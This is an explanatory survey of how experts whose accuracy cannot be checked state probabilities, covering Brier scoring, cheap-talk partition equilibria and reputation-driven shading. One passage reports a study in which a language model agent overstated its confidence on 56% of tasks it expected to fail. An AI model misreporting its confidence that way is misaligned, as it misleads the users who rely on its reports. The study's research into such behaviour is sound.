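# How experts whose accuracy cannot be checked announce probabilities

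## Stated probabilities, private beliefs and the difficulty of checking them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a one-in-ten chance of a recession within the year. Doctors, economists, engineers and intelligence analysts give such forecasts to people who must act on them and who usually cannot reproduce the reasoning behind them. Statisticians have developed ways to score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Game theorists, who study choices in which each party's best move depends on what the other expects, ask what an expert with their own interests will tell a listener who cannot verify it. Some forecasts will not be scored for decades, if ever, so the listener must rely on guesses about the expert.

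Suppose a geologist tells a town council that the slope above the town has a 70% chance of slipping within thirty years. Before the meeting, three councillors each thought the chance was 50%. One believes the geologist and moves to 70%. Another thinks geologists exaggerate risks when they want money for drainage, and moves only to 60%. The third remembers that a false alarm damaged the career of the geologist's predecessor, suspects she is understating the risk, and moves to 80%.

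The same arithmetic covers all three, and Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, sets it out in a survey of the field. The listener treats the announcement as a piece of data, much like a laboratory reading. How probable is it that the geologist would say "70%" if the slope is going to slip, and how probable if it is not? Write L₁ and L₀ for the two answers, and π for the listener's earlier probability. Bayes' rule then gives

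new probability = L₁π / (L₁π + L₀(1 − π)).

When π is one half, a councillor's updated probability depends only on the ratio of L₁ to L₀. The trusting councillor estimates this ratio at 7 to 3, the suspicious one at 3 to 2, and the one who suspects caution at 4 to 1. A councillor who thought the geologist would say "70%" whatever the state of the slope would estimate it at 1 to 1 and keep a probability of 50%.

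The *belief* is the probability that the geologist privately holds. The *announcement* is the probability she states. The *induced belief* is the probability a listener holds after interpreting the announcement, and each of the three listeners in the council chamber has one. Valsecchi (2023), in *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias*, distinguishes these quantities and also separates two suspicions that the councillor has so far conflated. He may think that the geologist believes 60% but announces 70%, or that she sincerely believes 70% but overrates her evidence. Valsecchi calls this second kind of systematic error, which occurs in honest forecasts, *statistical bias*. Either way, the councillor *discounts* the announcement by shifting it back toward his prior, and he cannot tell from the number which suspicion is right.

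### Why the listener cannot check

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, distinguish events with a scheduled date, such as next quarter's growth figure, from events that can happen at any time, such as wars, technological breakthroughs and volcanic eruptions. If a forecast gives the probability of an unscheduled event within thirty years, an evaluator learns the outcome early only if the event happens early. Otherwise, the evaluator has to wait the full thirty years.

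The slope will also slip once or not at all, and that single outcome can refute only an announcement of 0% or 100%. If it slips, the geologist who said 70% looks better than a rival who said 30%, but only by odds of 7 to 3. The probability of an essentially unique event can rest only on personal judgement, a point Valsecchi takes from the statistician Dennis Lindley and his colleagues.

Waiting matters more because the councillors cannot inspect the grounds for the forecast. The geologist bases her number on borehole readings, comparisons with other valleys and a feel for the rock that she may be unable to put into words, and a lay listener cannot recover these from the number. The councillors might judge her by her past record instead, but such records are hard to collect, and a specialist in rare events may have almost none.

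Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If the council drains the slope and it holds, nobody learns whether it would have slipped otherwise. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes this problem in its model of an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user, who then either hands the agent the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

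### Calibration, the Brier score and honest reporting

Checking is routine when the outcomes of many forecasts are known. An expert has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, when she says 70%, the event should happen about 70% of the time. The standard score goes back to Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a US Weather Bureau paper on how to stop forecasters from gaming the verification system. In the modern form, used in Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the penalty for one forecast is (q − y)², where q is the announced probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

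Suppose an expert says 70% on ten occasions and the event happens on seven. Her penalty is 0.09 for each of the seven and 0.49 for each of the other three, an average of 0.21. Had she said 90% every time, the penalties would have been 0.01 and 0.81, and the average would have been 0.25. Saying 50% every time would also have given an average of 0.25.

Calibration alone is a weak test. In Brier's own example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19, where lower is better. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

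What makes the score useful against strategic experts is a small piece of algebra. Let p be the expert's belief and q her announcement. By her own lights she expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the event, and her announcement can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when she announces her belief and positive otherwise. So if she is paid a fixed fee minus a multiple of the score and cares only about her average pay, she does best by announcing exactly what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Even an expert whose belief is badly mistaken expects to do best by reporting it.

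All of this depends on the payment. If nobody will ever compute the geologist's score, the term (q − p)² drops out of her calculation, and the payment no longer gives her a reason to set q equal to p. What she announces then depends only on how it will affect what the council does and what people think of her.

Even when a forecaster is sure to be paid according to a score, the payment can fail to encourage honesty if its date depends on the outcome. In an example from Hoga and Lehmann, Alice leads a best-of-three match by one game, and a forecaster who will receive a Brier-scored payment as soon as the match ends must say how likely she is to win. If the players are equally good, the honest answer is 75%. But if the forecaster values money after the second game twice as highly as money after the third, the best answer by their formula is about 83%. The match can end early only if Alice wins,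 so the forecaster gives extra weight to being right in that case. Asked about her opponent's chances, the same forecaster would say about 17% instead of 25%. The forecaster overstates the probability of whichever outcome can be confirmed early, which for the geologist is a landslide.

### What gets through when talk is cheap

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. The basic result comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert privately observes a number and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action that matters to both. Here the expert is the geologist, the listener is the council, and the number is her belief, which as far as the council knows is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The council chooses a level of precaution, also between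 0 and 1, and wants it to equal her belief. She wants it to be higher than her belief by a fixed amount b, the *preference bias*, which both sides know. Each side loses the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wanted.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium here. Suppose b is 0.1 and the council takes every announcement literally. A geologist who believes 50% wants precaution of 0.6, so she says 60%. If the council expects this and subtracts ten points, she has a reason to add twenty. There can still be a *partition equilibrium*, in which she reveals only which interval her belief lies in. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work out this case in *Noisy talk*. The most informative outcome has two messages, which amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The council answers the low message with 0.15 and the high one with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A geologist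 whose belief is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which lies halfway between those responses, so she does not care which message she sends. Geologists with lower beliefs prefer the low message and those with higher beliefs prefer the high one, so none of them gains by lying.

The upper interval has to be wider. At the boundary the geologist is tempted to move up, and only a response that overshoots what she wants will hold her back. In lecture notes that derive the intervals step by step, Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the bias. Since the lengths must add up to 1, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a test of honesty in language models, tabulates the finest partition for several biases:

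| Preference bias b | Intervals | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none: nothing gets through |

Even a small bias toward precaution makes an expert's warnings much less informative. With a bias of only 0.04, a geologist who believes an event is 51% likely and one who believes it is 99% likely send the same message, while geologists whose beliefs are near zero can convey them quite precisely. An expert whom everyone knows to favour precaution is easier to believe when she is reassuring.

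In this model, the council learns less than the geologist knows, but it is not misled. With a bias of 0.1, the two-message outcome leaves the council with an expected squared error of 0.031, against 0.083 if it heard nothing, so even two messages remove more than half of the error. The vagueness hurts the geologist as much as the council, and before looking at her evidence she would choose to commit to reporting it honestly, but she has no way to do so. A "babbling" outcome, in which the council ignores her and she has no reason to say anything meaningful, is also always possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such partitions exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

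Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about stated percentages. First, its messages have no meaning of their own, so "70%" or any other word could stand for "above 0.3". We can call an announcement exaggerated only if we read it literally, as most listeners do. Second, in the model the council knows the expert's bias exactly and doesn't doubt her competence, whereas the three councillors disagreed about both.

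In *signalling*, by contrast, the listener believes a message because some types of expert would find it too costly or too risky to send. A type is one of the versions of the expert that the listener cannot tell apart. Dean writes that signalling stays honest because costs differ between types, whereas cheap talk costs every type nothing. Suppose the geologist lives under the slope and sells her house for half of what it would be worth on safe ground. That makes financial sense only if she thinks she is more likely than not to lose it, so the council can learn something from the sale that it could not learn from her words. A public bet would provide similar evidence, provided somebody will be around to settle it. A third possibility is evidence the listener can verify, which the expert may withhold but cannot lie about. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces this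 idea to work from 1981. For most long-range forecasts, the expert can offer neither a costly signal nor verifiable evidence.

### Two distortions, each with two benchmarks

An *over-extreme announcement* is a stated probability closer to 0 or 1 than some benchmark. *Overstated uncertainty* is the reverse, a stated probability closer to one half than the benchmark, or a stated range wider than it. The benchmark may be the expert's belief or the observed frequency of the event, and the verdict can change with the choice. Imagine three experts who each make a hundred forecasts at the same stated probability, on events of which 70 happen:

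| Belief | Announcement | Frequency | Against the belief | Against the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | honest | over-extreme |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | over-extreme | over-extreme |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | overstated uncertainty | calibrated |

Suppose three experts forecast events that happen 70% of the time. The first believes the probability is 90% and says so, and is sincerely overconfident. The second believes it is 70% but says 90%, knowingly exaggerating, and has the same outcome record as the first. The third believes it is 90% but says 70%, so her stated probabilities match the outcomes only because her caution happens to cancel her error.

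Real records are just as ambiguous. Brier published a tally of 85 Weather Bureau rain forecasts. Rain fell half the time when forecasters gave it a chance of 80% or more, and one time in ten when they gave it between 20% and 39%. Compared with these frequencies, the high forecasts were too extreme and the low ones too uncertain, and a single tendency to overstate the chance of rain would produce both errors. The forecasters may have misjudged the weather, or they may have deliberately raised their forecasts because they expected more complaints about unpredicted rain than about false alarms. Brier's advice that they adjust their scale is sound in either case, but the tally doesn't show which explanation is right.

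A strategic expert can exploit this ambiguity. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, because a user who expects honesty will see a confident report followed by failure as an honest mistake. An agent that privately expects to fail can therefore claim high confidence, collect its fee and keep its reputation for honesty. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's place, they gave it its true chance of success, so they knew its belief and could measure the gap between belief and report directly. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that this probability implied it would fail more often than not. Nobody has that figure for a human forecaster, so tests that try to separate strategy from error have to look for circumstances that would change a strategic announcement but not a sincere one.

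## Why an expert who expects to be discounted exaggerates

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the geologist overstates the danger because she wants more precaution than the council does. She can have a reason to overstate it even if she wants whatever is best for the town and the council knows this. If the council thinks she overrates her evidence and she disagrees, she can raise her stated probability to offset the discount she expects.

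Valsecchi studies an expert in this position who gives the same listener one forecast on each of two separate questions. The listener learns the first outcome before he hears the second forecast. In the first forecast, the expert's concern for her reputation also pulls her toward caution. The second shows the effect of the listener's doubt alone, because she has no later forecast to protect.

### What the council does with an honest number

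The slope will either slip or hold, and before the geologist speaks, both sides give each outcome a probability of one half. The council then chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The right level is 1 if the slope will slip and 0 if it will hold, and both sides lose the square of the difference between the chosen level and the right one. (Valsecchi numbers the states −1 and 1, which multiplies every loss by four and changes nothing else.) With this loss, the council does best to set precaution equal to its own probability of a slip, so the geologist's words affect the town only through the council's belief.

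If the expert believes the probability is p and the council ends up believing it is w, her expected loss is (w − p)² + p(1 − p). This is the expected Brier score with the council's belief in place of her announcement, and it is smallest when w equals p. Her announcement affects her loss only by changing w, so she will state whatever number leads the council to believe p.

The council, for its part, suspects a statistical bias η somewhere between 0 and 1. If η is 0, it should adopt her honest forecasts as they stand, and if η is 1, it should ignore them. In between, it treats a forecast as a mixture, with weight 1 − η on a perfectly calibrated expert and weight η on pure noise. The likelihoods that go into Bayes' rule for an honest forecast p are then

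L₁ = 2(1 − η)p + η and L₀ = 2(1 − η)(1 − p) + η.

They add up to 2, so with a prior of one half the new probability is (1 − η)p + η/2. The council does not know η, but only its expected value h matters here, because the expression is linear in η. A forecast that the council takes as honest induces the belief

(1 − h)p + h/2.

In other words, the council keeps a fraction 1 − h of the forecast's distance from one half and throws the rest away. With h = 0.2 it keeps four-fifths:

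| Geologist's belief | Council's belief if she states it honestly | Number that would bring the council to her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 66% | 75% |
| 80% | 74% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% |
| 95% | 86% | none |

A geologist who believes a slope is 70% likely to fail wants to say 75%, so that the council will settle on 70% after discounting what she says. If her belief is above 90%, she can't exaggerate enough, because a council that assumes she is honest will settle on only 90% even if she announces 100%. She has no temptation to exaggerate at 50%, but the temptation grows as her belief moves away from 50% in either direction. When she thinks the slope will probably hold, she wants to make it sound safer than she believes it is.

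Her 75% is more extreme than her own belief, and more extreme than the observed frequency whether she or the council is right about her accuracy. If she is right, such slopes slip 70% of the time, and by exaggerating she has brought the council to the correct probability. If the council's suspicion is right, they slip 66% of the time, and she has kept the council from making a sound correction.

### Why honesty fails although interests agree

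A council that understands this will infer from her 75% that she believes 70%, apply its usual discount and return to 66%. To get it to 70%, she now has to say 81%. If the council sees through that as well, she has to say 89%, and after that 99%. Each round increases the distance between her announcement and 50% by a quarter, so the next round would require her to announce 111%.

Valsecchi's proof that no honest equilibrium exists does not rely on these rounds. Suppose the council's possible responses included every probability in some range, such as 60% to 65%. A geologist who believed 62% could then choose a message that brought the council to exactly 62%, and only a geologist with that belief would choose it. On hearing it, the council would know that she believed 62% and would discount that to 59.6%, so the message could not bring the council to 62%. Only a belief of one half avoids this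 contradiction, because the discount leaves it unchanged.

The council's responses must therefore be separate points with gaps between them, and the geologist picks the point nearest to her belief. This is a partition equilibrium, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, except that here the two sides want the same thing and disagree only about how much weight her evidence deserves.

### Where the cut-offs fall

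Call the cut-offs y[0] = 0, y[1], y[2] and so on up to y[n] = 1, where n is the number of messages. In this model every belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. When the council learns that the geologist's belief lies between y[i−1] and y[i], it takes the midpoint and discounts it:

w[i] = (1 − h)(y[i−1] + y[i])/2 + h/2.

A geologist whose belief sits exactly on the cut-off y[i] must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Since her loss depends on squared distance, y[i] has to lie halfway between w[i] and w[i+1]. Writing that out and collecting terms gives

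(1 − h)(y[i−1] + y[i+1])/2 + h = (1 + h)y[i].

With h = 0.2 and four messages, the middle cut-off is 1/2 by symmetry. For the lowest cut-off, y[1], the left side is 0.8 × (0 + 1/2)/2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the right side is 1.2 × y[1], so y[1] is 1/3. The highest cut-off is 2/3, also by symmetry. After hearing one of the four messages, the council puts the probability at about 23%, 43%, 57% or 77%. A geologist who believes 70% and one who believes 99% send the same message, so the council settles on 77% in both cases.

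The outer intervals are the widest because the disagreement is greatest there. Rearranged, the condition gives the difference in length between the interval above a cut-off and the interval below it:

(4h/(1 − h)) × (y[i] − 1/2).

At h = 0.2 the first factor equals 1, so the difference at the cut-off of 1/3 is −1/6, which matches the lengths of the intervals on either side, 1/3 and 1/6. In Crawford and Sobel's model the difference is the same at every cut-off, which limits the number of intervals. In this model it shrinks to zero near one half, so more and thinner intervals always fit in the middle. Valsecchi shows that an equilibrium exists for every number of messages.

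But the extra messages add little, because experts who are close to undecided use nearly all of them. The last column of the table below gives the reduction in the council's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing, as a share of the reduction under full honesty. These shares follow from Valsecchi's payoff formula, using the council's own view of the geologist.

| Messages (h = 0.2) | Cut-offs | Highest belief the council reaches | Share of the benefit of full honesty |
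|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.750 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.333, 0.500, 0.667 | 0.767 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.313, 0.438, 0.500, 0.563, 0.688 | 0.775 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 0.309, 0.427, 0.472, ... and their mirror images | 0.776 | 94% |

Even with unlimited messages available, geologists whose belief is below about 0.31 all send one message, and those whose belief is above about 0.69 all send another. These two intervals contain 62% of all possible beliefs. The remaining intervals shrink toward 0.5, each about 38% as long as the one before it.

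The average loss is modest. A council that hears only whether the geologist thinks a landslide is more likely than not gets three-quarters of the benefit it could get from honest probabilities. But the loss falls on confident forecasts, which matter most to a council that would evacuate the valley at 95% but only drain the slope at 70%. The model's squared loss has no such threshold, so it understates what this council would lose.

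The pooling is also much larger than the suspicion that causes it. In the limit of many messages, each outer block has length √h/(1 + √h), and no message takes the council above 1 − √h/2. Because of the square root, a slight doubt does surprising harm:

| Expected bias h | Honest 90% taken at | Beliefs in the top block | Highest belief the council reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.6% | above 91% | 95% |
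| 0.04 | 88.4% | above 83% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 82% | above 69% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 70% | above 59% | 65% |

A council with h = 0.01 would lower an honest report of 90% by less than half a percentage point, but it still cannot tell a geologist who believes 92% from one who is certain. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the council and the geologist would both gain if she could commit to honesty.

In equilibrium, an incentive to exaggerate need not make experts overstate on average. Suppose each of the four messages is named after the midpoint of its interval, so that the top one is "83%". A geologist who believes 70% and one who believes 95% then both say 83%. The first overstates, the second understates, and on average the announcement matches the belief. A researcher who could see both beliefs and announcements would find too few distinctions among confident forecasts but no general tendency to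 overstate. *Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015) therefore defines exaggeration as an incentive to misreport to a listener who takes the number literally. The prediction of inflated percentages applies most directly where listeners do not fully account for this incentive.

### Overconfident and underconfident senders

An earlier model also has an expert who exaggerates with good intentions. In *Broadcasting Opinions with an Overconfident Sender* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2004), a sender chooses from a fixed list of messages to address an audience of receivers. The receivers think her signal shows the truth with a certain probability and is otherwise noise. An overconfident sender puts that probability higher than they do. She is altruistic and wants their estimate to be as close as possible to her own.

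Admati and Pfleiderer reported in *Noisytalk.com* (2001), a working paper on the same problem, that an overconfident sender tends to exaggerate and uses the extreme messages more often. Valsecchi's four-message case fits this description, because the top and bottom messages together cover two-thirds of the possible beliefs, but would cover only half if the four intervals were equal. A receiver who sees many top ratings from such a sender should read each as less precise than a rating near the middle.

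Overconfidence makes the audience worse off in some settings but not in others. When every value of the unknown quantity is equally likely, it always reduces the information that reaches the audience, according to Valsecchi's account of the model. With other distributions, there may be several equilibria, and Admati and Pfleiderer find that overconfidence can eliminate the less informative ones. Overconfidence can also help when sending a message is costly.

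Kawamura's model covers both underconfident and overconfident senders. The unknown state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender receives a signal that either equals the state or is noise. She thinks it equals the state with probability c, her confidence. The receiver thinks this probability is t, his estimate of her competence. Each knows the other's probability. If she reports a signal s honestly, the receiver's action is ts + (1 − t)/2, but she wants it to be cs + (1 − c)/2. When c = 1 and t = 1 − h, the receiver's formula is Valsecchi's discount, and the cut-offs are the same as in Valsecchi's model.

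If c equals t, so that the sender and receiver agree on how reliable her signal is, and she has no preference bias, she can report the signal in full, even if both think it is noise four times out of ten. A poor expert who knows her limits can report what she saw and let the receiver discount it. In all these models, the problem comes from disagreement about reliability, not from low reliability alone.

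The sender wants to exaggerate when c is greater than t, because the receiver reacts too weakly for her taste, and to moderate when c is less than t, because he reacts too strongly. Suppose a sender with c = 0.55 gets a signal of 0.9 and faces a receiver who trusts her completely (t = 1). She wants him to act on 0.72, so she would report 0.72 if he took her literally. In equilibrium, moderation reverses the pattern of the intervals, so that the middle ones are the widest and the extreme messages carry the most information, and only a limited number of messages is possible.

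With c = 0.55 and t = 1, that number is three. The cut-offs fall at 1/12 and 11/12, so the sender gives the middle message, in effect "I'm not sure", five times out of six. The receiver's expected squared error is 0.0483, compared with 0.0208 in the equilibrium with two messages, which divides the range at one half, and 0.0833 if he heard nothing. He does better with two messages than with three because a yes-or-no question doesn't let the sender give a middle answer. In his 2013 version, Kawamura says that the sender prefers three messages, but under his utility function her expected loss is 0.080 with three and 0.077 with two, so with these values she also prefers the yes-or-no question.

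An even less confident sender may prefer to stay silent. At c = 0.4, no equilibrium can support more than two messages. The receiver gains as much from them as before, but the sender expects a loss of 0.0958 if she speaks and 0.0833 if she does not, because she thinks he will make too much of whatever she says. Kawamura connects this with what psychologists call communication apprehension, the tendency of shy people to avoid exchanges in which they have something to offer.

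The two-message equilibrium exists however over- or underconfident the expert is, as long as she has no preference bias. She can say only "more likely than not" or "less likely than not", so she can neither exaggerate nor moderate her report. A council unsure whether its geologist overrates or underrates her own judgement can safely ask her which of the two applies, though it gives up any finer detail.

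When the sender has a preference bias, some overconfidence can help her communicate. Suppose the receiver puts her competence at t = 0.8 and she wants an action 0.25 higher than the one she thinks best for him. If she shares his estimate of her competence, her message conveys no information, because Kawamura's limit on the bias for an informative equilibrium is then t/4, or 0.2. If she is certain of her signal (c = 1), the limit rises to (2c − t)/4, or 0.3, and she can at least separate signals below about 0.08 from the rest. When she sees a low signal, her preference tempts her to report a higher one and her overconfidence tempts her to report a lower one, so the two partly cancel. Underconfidence lowers the limit.

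Research on professional judgement does not settle which case is more common. Kawamura cites findings of overconfidence among lawyers, policy experts and security analysts, but also a study in which physicians were more often underconfident than overconfident about their diagnoses. These studies check experts' confidence against the facts, whereas his model compares experts' opinion of themselves with their listeners' opinion of them. An analyst who overrates herself will therefore still moderate her reports if her clients overrate her even more.

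### Can both sides know that they disagree?

These models require an open disagreement in which neither side changes its view. The council expects a bias of 0.2, the geologist is sure there is none, and each knows what the other believes. Most of game theory excludes this through the *common prior assumption*, which holds that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event when those probabilities are common knowledge. Valsecchi acknowledges that her model breaks the assumption. If the geologist's belief became public, she and the council would still knowingly disagree about the slope.

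The objection is that rational people would not stay in this position. The council's doubt is evidence, so the geologist ought to ask what it is based on. If it is based on nothing, the council ought to ask why it has the doubt. The intuition, as Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg put it in *Common Priors*, is that it would be strange if rational beliefs depended on arbitrary starting points. Valsecchi cites a related argument by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine that differences in priors are hard to justify as the long-run result of a learning process. Players with enough experience to predict each other's strategies should also have had enough to learn how accurate the expert is.

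If the objection succeeds, the expert no longer has a reason to exaggerate. A geologist who came to share the council's doubt would herself lower the 70% to 66%. She could then report the unadjusted 70% and be content when the council discounted it to 66%, as in Kawamura's case where c equals t.

Some replies defend only the model's coherence. Aumann himself pointed out that distinct priors are mathematically consistent. Maschler, Solan and Zamir observe that theorists can compute equilibria without a common prior, and that belief systems with a common prior make up a vanishingly small part of all possible ones. Neither point shows that sensible people do disagree in this way. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, challenges the assumption by asking why economists who readily accept that tastes are personal refuse to treat probabilities the same way. *Common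 Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the worry that a modeller who drops the assumption could explain anything. Valsecchi's model supports that paper's position, since a given h and a given number of messages fix every cut-off.

For long-range forecasts, the most important reply is that learning may not remove disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two people who watch the same endless series of signals but are unsure how the signals relate to the truth. If their priors differ, they can disagree forever. The geologist and the council have far less evidence than that, and may never see a single outcome that bears on her skill with slopes like this one. The argument from long-run learning therefore has little force when nobody can check the expert.

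Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg also point to Robin Hanson's essay *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Its title suggests that a disagreement can be stable only if the two sides also disagree about where their starting opinions came from. Many experts and their clients seem to disagree in this way. The geologist attributes her confidence to twenty years of fieldwork and the council's doubt to a newspaper story, while the council attributes its doubt to experience with consultants and her confidence to professional pride.

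The result also doesn't depend on the expert being stubborn. On one reading of Valsecchi's set-up, the geologist assigns probability 1 to her having no bias, so no record of failures could change her mind, which is hard to defend as rational. Kawamura's formulas show that a much smaller disagreement is enough. When the receiver's estimate of her competence is t = 0.8, a sender who is certain of her signal (c = 1) pools 31% of signals at each end, even in the most informative equilibrium. If she lowers her own estimate halfway to his, to c = 0.9, she still pools 25% at each end. At c = 0.81 she pools 10% at each end, and she is fully honest only if she agrees with him completely.

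The expert must also know the size of the discount, which is a harder condition to meet. The geologist's three councillors each read the same number differently, so an announcement that corrects for one of them misleads another. Suppose she believes 70% and addresses only two people, both of whom take her number as honest. One adopts it and the other discounts it with h = 0.2. If she wants to minimize the squared distance between each person's resulting belief and her own, weighting both equally, her best announcement is about 72%, which brings the first to 72% and the second to about 68%.

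## Why an expert protecting a reputation may sound less certain

So far the geologist has had nothing to fear from being wrong. That changes if the council will compare her forecast with what the slope does and use the result to decide how much to trust her next time. She then has to consider how each number she might announce would look afterward. Economists have mostly studied this motive in experts who want to seem well informed. According to *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), experts in these economists' models commonly slant their reports toward what the listener already believes.

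### Yes-or-no reports

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about her *reputation*, meaning the council's estimate of her ability after seeing both her report and the outcome. She has no stake in the council's decision and knows no more about her own ability than the council does.

In the simplest case, the geologist's survey of the slope gives one of two readings, "slip" or "hold". A geologist of ability t gets the correct reading with probability (1 + t)/2, so one of ability 0 is right half the time and one of ability 1 is always right. If the average ability, T, is 0.4, a reading is correct 70% of the time.

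Suppose half of all geologists have ability 0 and the other half have ability 0.8, which makes the average 0.4. The council starts with a 50% chance that it has hired one of the able ones. If it expects an honest report and the report matches the outcome, that chance rises to 64%. If the report turns out wrong, the chance falls to 17%. The geologist therefore wants to name whichever outcome she thinks more likely, and this is the outcome her survey points to only if the survey outweighs the prior. Honest reporting is an equilibrium when the prior probability of a slip lies between

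(1 − T)/2 and (1 + T)/2,

or between 0.3 and 0.7 when T is 0.4.

If the prior probability of a slip is 60% and the survey indicates "hold", the geologist believes a slip is 39% likely and reports "hold". If the prior is 80%, she still believes a slip is 63% likely after the same reading, so she does better to report "slip". She would also report "slip" if the survey indicated it, so the council, knowing this, learns nothing from her report. More able experts can report honestly over a wider range of priors because their readings can outweigh a stronger prior.

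Even inside the range, three outcomes are possible. The geologist may report honestly, the council may ignore her altogether, or she may report some contrary readings and suppress others. In the third outcome, at a prior of 60%, a geologist with a "hold" reading reports it two times out of three and says "slip" the rest of the time. The council knows that some "slip" reports are insincere, so it gives her less credit when they come true and less blame when they don't. This leaves her indifferent between the two reports.

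### Why degrees of confidence are harder to convey

In this example, a geologist with a "hold" reading at a prior of 60% reports it honestly because her only alternative is to contradict it, and a slight temptation to please the council isn't enough to make her do that. When evidence comes in degrees, she can shade her report slightly, and a slight temptation can be enough for that. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that honest reporting then fails over every range of evidence that bears on her ability, except in special cases that a small change in the prior or in her preferences would eliminate.

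The reason is easiest to see when the expert forecasts a quantity, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has private data pointing to 6%. If the public and private information are equally reliable, her best estimate is 4%. A market that expects honesty would infer from a forecast of 4% that her data pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of 4%, so data pointing to 4% would probably look more accurate afterwards than data pointing to 6%. To make the market think she had such data, she announces 3%.

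*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) traces the conflict to public information. The forecaster uses this information to improve her prediction, while the market removes its effect to see what she contributed. She would like the market to believe that her whole prediction came from private evidence.

This also explains the main exceptions. If there is no public information, the expert's best estimate is the same as her private signal, so she can report honestly. She can also report honestly if her signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because no other number has any real chance of matching the outcome exactly.

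For probabilities, the relevant model is in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional advice* (2006). The expert's evidence again varies in strength, and the event either happens or does not. It helps to work with odds, the probability of a slip divided by the probability that the slope holds. If the council takes her announcement literally, the paper's payoff formula implies that the best announcement is

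announced odds = prior odds × √(odds of her belief),

as long as her evidence could have been strong enough to justify that number. With an even prior, a geologist who believes 70% announces about 60%, and one who believes 90% announces 75%. Both overstate their uncertainty relative to their beliefs.

When the council already considers one outcome more likely, the same motive can make her sound more certain. Suppose the council starts at 60% that the slope will slip, and her survey tells her nothing, so she also believes 60%. She announces 65%, because she thinks the slope will probably slip, and if it does, the council will credit her with having foreseen it. If her survey instead cancels the prior and leaves her at 50%, she announces 60%, the council's own estimate. Wanting to appear accurate moves her announcement toward the outcome the council expects, which makes her sound cautious only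 when the council has no strong expectation.

### What a sceptical council can still learn

A council that understands the shading will correct for it, and the geologist will then want to shade further. The result is a partition equilibrium, as in the models of exaggeration. In *Professional advice*, she can send at most two messages, so the council can learn which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

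In the growth example, the forecaster can say only whether her data point above or below 2%. If growth has a standard deviation of two points around 2%, "above" leads the market to expect about 3.1%. An honest forecast would be 4% from a forecaster whose data point to 6%, and 2.25% from one whose data point to 2.5%, so 3.1% is too cautious for the first and too bold for the second. These errors average out over all forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore conclude that equilibrium forecasts are imprecise but not shaded. Forecasts systematically pulled toward the consensus are more likely to come from forecasters whose audience takes them at their word.

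The council may not get even two messages. When T is 0.5 and readings take only two values, an expert can be honest at any prior from 25% to 75%. When the strength of her evidence varies continuously, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that she can say something informative only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. With such evidence, she cannot credibly tell the council anything informative at priors below one third or above two thirds, however good her reputation.

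The range is so narrow because contradicting the prior is risky. Suppose the prior probability of a slip is 60% and only geologists with very strong evidence for safety say "hold". The council will take "hold" as a sign that a geologist has very strong evidence, and will think much less of her if the slope slips. Saying "slip" reveals almost nothing about her evidence, so it hardly risks her reputation. With T at 0.5, even a geologist with the strongest possible evidence for safety, who believes that a slip is only 33% likely, would rather say "slip".

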